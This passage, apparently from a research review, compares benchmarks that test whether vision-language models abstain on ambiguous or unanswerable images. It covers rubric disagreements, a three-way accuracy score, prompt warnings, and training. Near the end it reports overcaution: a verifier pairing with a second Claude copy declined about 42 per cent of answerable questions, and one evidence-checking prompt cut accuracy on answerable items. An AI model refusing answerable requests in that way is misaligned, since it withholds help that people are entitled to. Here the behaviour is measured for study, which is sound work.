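| Qwen | Each step | 54.1% | 61.6% | 91.1% | 4.8% |
| Gemma | None | 60.1% | 59.0% | 12.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemma | Final response | 62.6% | 55.4% | 28.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemma | Each step | 63.2% | 63.6% | 38.8% | 1.8% |

Rewarding each step produced the most abstentions on ambiguous pictures under both rubrics, but the size of the gain is much less certain. For Gemma, it was 4.6 points under one rubric and 26.7 under the other, each from a single training run.

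The two rubrics also produce incompatible counts from the same responses. Under the two-label rubric, untrained Gemma declined because of ambiguity on 59 per cent of the 931 pairs, or 549. Under the three-label rubric, it did so on at most 12.1 per cent, or 113. GPT-5.4, the judge, must therefore have labelled at least 436 responses differently under the two rubrics. Reddy and colleagues warn that the two sets of rates aren't comparable because the categories differ, but both are supposed to count abstentions caused by ambiguity. One likely reason for the difference is that the two-label rubric has no label for a model that fails to answer for some other reason, so the judge had to give such responses one of the two labels. CIFAR-10H's raters likewise had to choose a label when they couldn't recognise a picture.

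Requiring all three models on the panel to agree protects against one model's mistakes but not against mistakes they share. The models' judgments that a picture is ambiguous also don't show that people interpret it differently. A more direct test would ask people whether each scene is safe and check whether they disagree. With five people per pair, this would have taken 4,655 answers, less than a hundredth of the number collected for CIFAR-10H.

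Human raters might have rejected some of the pairs. One published example pairs a clear picture of a warehouse full of cardboard boxes with a question requesting investment advice about a financial product that the picture supposedly shows. The question doesn't match the picture, but Reddy and colleagues' definition requires the ambiguity to remain when the question is removed, so this pair doesn't meet it.

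### Whether an ambiguous picture must be declined

*CHASE*, a study of simulated videos, contains the plainest statement of the choice to treat ambiguity as a reason to abstain. Jhawar, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, built a system that watches pairs of tiny fluid-filled sacs and decides whether they are connected, separate or impossible to judge. They score it by three-way accuracy:

*T* = (1/*n*) Σ [*aᵢrᵢ* + (1 − *aᵢ*)(1 − *rᵢ*)*kᵢ*].

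For each of the *n* videos, *a* is 1 if the video is ambiguous, *r* is 1 if the system abstains, and *k* is 1 if its best guess is correct; otherwise each is 0. The system scores one point for abstaining on an ambiguous video or classifying a clear one correctly, and zero otherwise. Whether the sacs are connected is always known from the simulator, but a correct answer to an ambiguous video still scores zero.

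If a system assigns probability *π* to a video being ambiguous, and probability *p* to its guess being right if the video is clear, answering scores (1 − *π*)*p* on average and abstaining scores *π*. Answering is therefore better when *p* > *π*/(1 − *π*). At *π* = 0.1, *p* only has to exceed about 0.11. Three-way accuracy discourages answers to ambiguous videos but still rewards guessing on clear ones, because it has no extra penalty for a wrong answer.

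The score also depends on how many questions are unanswerable. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, 22 per cent of the questions are unanswerable, and three-way accuracy is about 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and about 48 per cent for GPT-4o. If half were unanswerable, GPT-5-mini would score 37 per cent and GPT-4o 54 per cent.

Three-way accuracy can distinguish systems that have similar coverage and selective risk. Jhawar and colleagues compared two systems that each answered about 80 per cent of the videos with nearly the same selective risk. Their own scored 9.75 points higher on three-way accuracy because more of its abstentions fell on ambiguous videos.

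The four studies of vision-language models don't all make the same choice:

| Study | Doubtful material | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Nalisnick | Damaged photographs | The original label; abstentions don't count |
| Wang and Nalisnick | Galaxies that volunteers disagree about | The most popular shape; abstentions don't count |
| Madhusudhan and colleagues | Questions with several defensible answers | Only abstention |
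| Zhang and colleagues | Targets less than 5 per cent visible | Only abstention, except on visibility |
| Zhang and colleagues | Partly hidden targets that reviewers couldn't judge | Nothing, because reviewers removed the questions |
| Reddy and colleagues | Scenes that could be safe or unsafe | Only abstention because of ambiguity |

None of these benchmarks scores a model against the share of people who would abstain. Even VisAlign's reliability score requires a single response to each Uncertain image, chosen by vote.

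### Does a model abstain because of the evidence or the prompt?

Madhusudhan and colleagues' ordinary prompt didn't mention abstention. Their stronger version warned that the user would be imprisoned and fined for any mistakes, and told the model to answer only if it was "super confident" and otherwise to say "I Don't Know". If the warning only made models more cautious, they would decline more questions of both kinds at similar rates. These are the shares that each model declined, with the figures for answerable questions calculated from the published rates:

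| Model and source | Ordinary prompt: unanswerable | Ordinary prompt: answerable | With warning: unanswerable | With warning: answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, exams | 1% | 0% | 42% | 5% |
| GPT-5, exams | 5% | 1% | 37% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 32B, exams | 4% | 1% | 18% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | 17% | 2% | 71% | 9% |
| GPT-5, documents | 2% | 1% | 54% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 32B, documents | 4% | 1% | 38% | 7% |

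The warning had a much larger effect on unanswerable questions, so the models were responding to something in the questions or pictures. Claude's abstention rate on unanswerable exam questions rose from 1 to 42 per cent with the warning, although the evidence was identical under both prompts. A low abstention rate under an ordinary prompt therefore doesn't show that a model can't detect missing evidence.

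The warning both gave permission to abstain and made mistakes sound serious. A prompt that only gave permission would have separated the two effects. Threats don't seem necessary to get a model to abstain. When the researchers left out the warning and asked Claude to consider what evidence was present and what was missing, it abstained on 63 per cent of the unanswerable exam questions and got 64 per cent of the answerable ones right, compared with 42 and 60 per cent with the warning. On the documents, though, the same request reduced Claude's accuracy on answerable questions from 67 to 46 per cent.

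Strong enough instructions can also make a model abstain for reasons that have little to do with missing evidence. In another setup, a second copy of Claude checked each answer and was told that approving a wrong answer was worse than abstaining. The pair declined 85 per cent of the unanswerable document questions, but also about 42 per cent of the answerable ones.

A large gap between answerable and unanswerable questions may partly reflect signs of editing. MM-AQA's answerable questions are unedited, while many of the unanswerable ones come with black rectangles or blurred pages. A model could do well by abstaining whenever a picture looks damaged, without checking whether the damage affects the answer. To test for this, the designers would need to damage only irrelevant parts of some pictures. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* provides this kind of check with pictures in which furniture hides part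 of the target but people can still answer the question.

Zhang and colleagues' standard prompt for those questions already allowed the answer "Cannot determine". When they also told GPT-5-mini to check whether the evidence was sufficient and the viewpoint reliable, its accuracy rose from 8 to 30 per cent on unanswerable questions but fell from 66 to 55 per cent on answerable ones. Its three-way accuracy therefore fell from about 53 to 49 per cent.

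Zhang and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash some of the questions without any picture. Of the questions that were unanswerable even with the picture, it abstained on only 49 per cent without the picture, compared with 56 per cent with it. A missing picture is obvious, so the model's failure to abstain can't be due only to the difficulty of noticing a hidden object.

Training changed behaviour more selectively than prompting did. After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on similar questions, its accuracy in new rooms rose from 53 to 75 per cent on answerable questions about hidden objects and from 69 to 95 per cent on unanswerable ones. On pictures with a misleading perspective, the trained model abstained in 86 per cent of cases and gave the true size relation in only 14 per cent.
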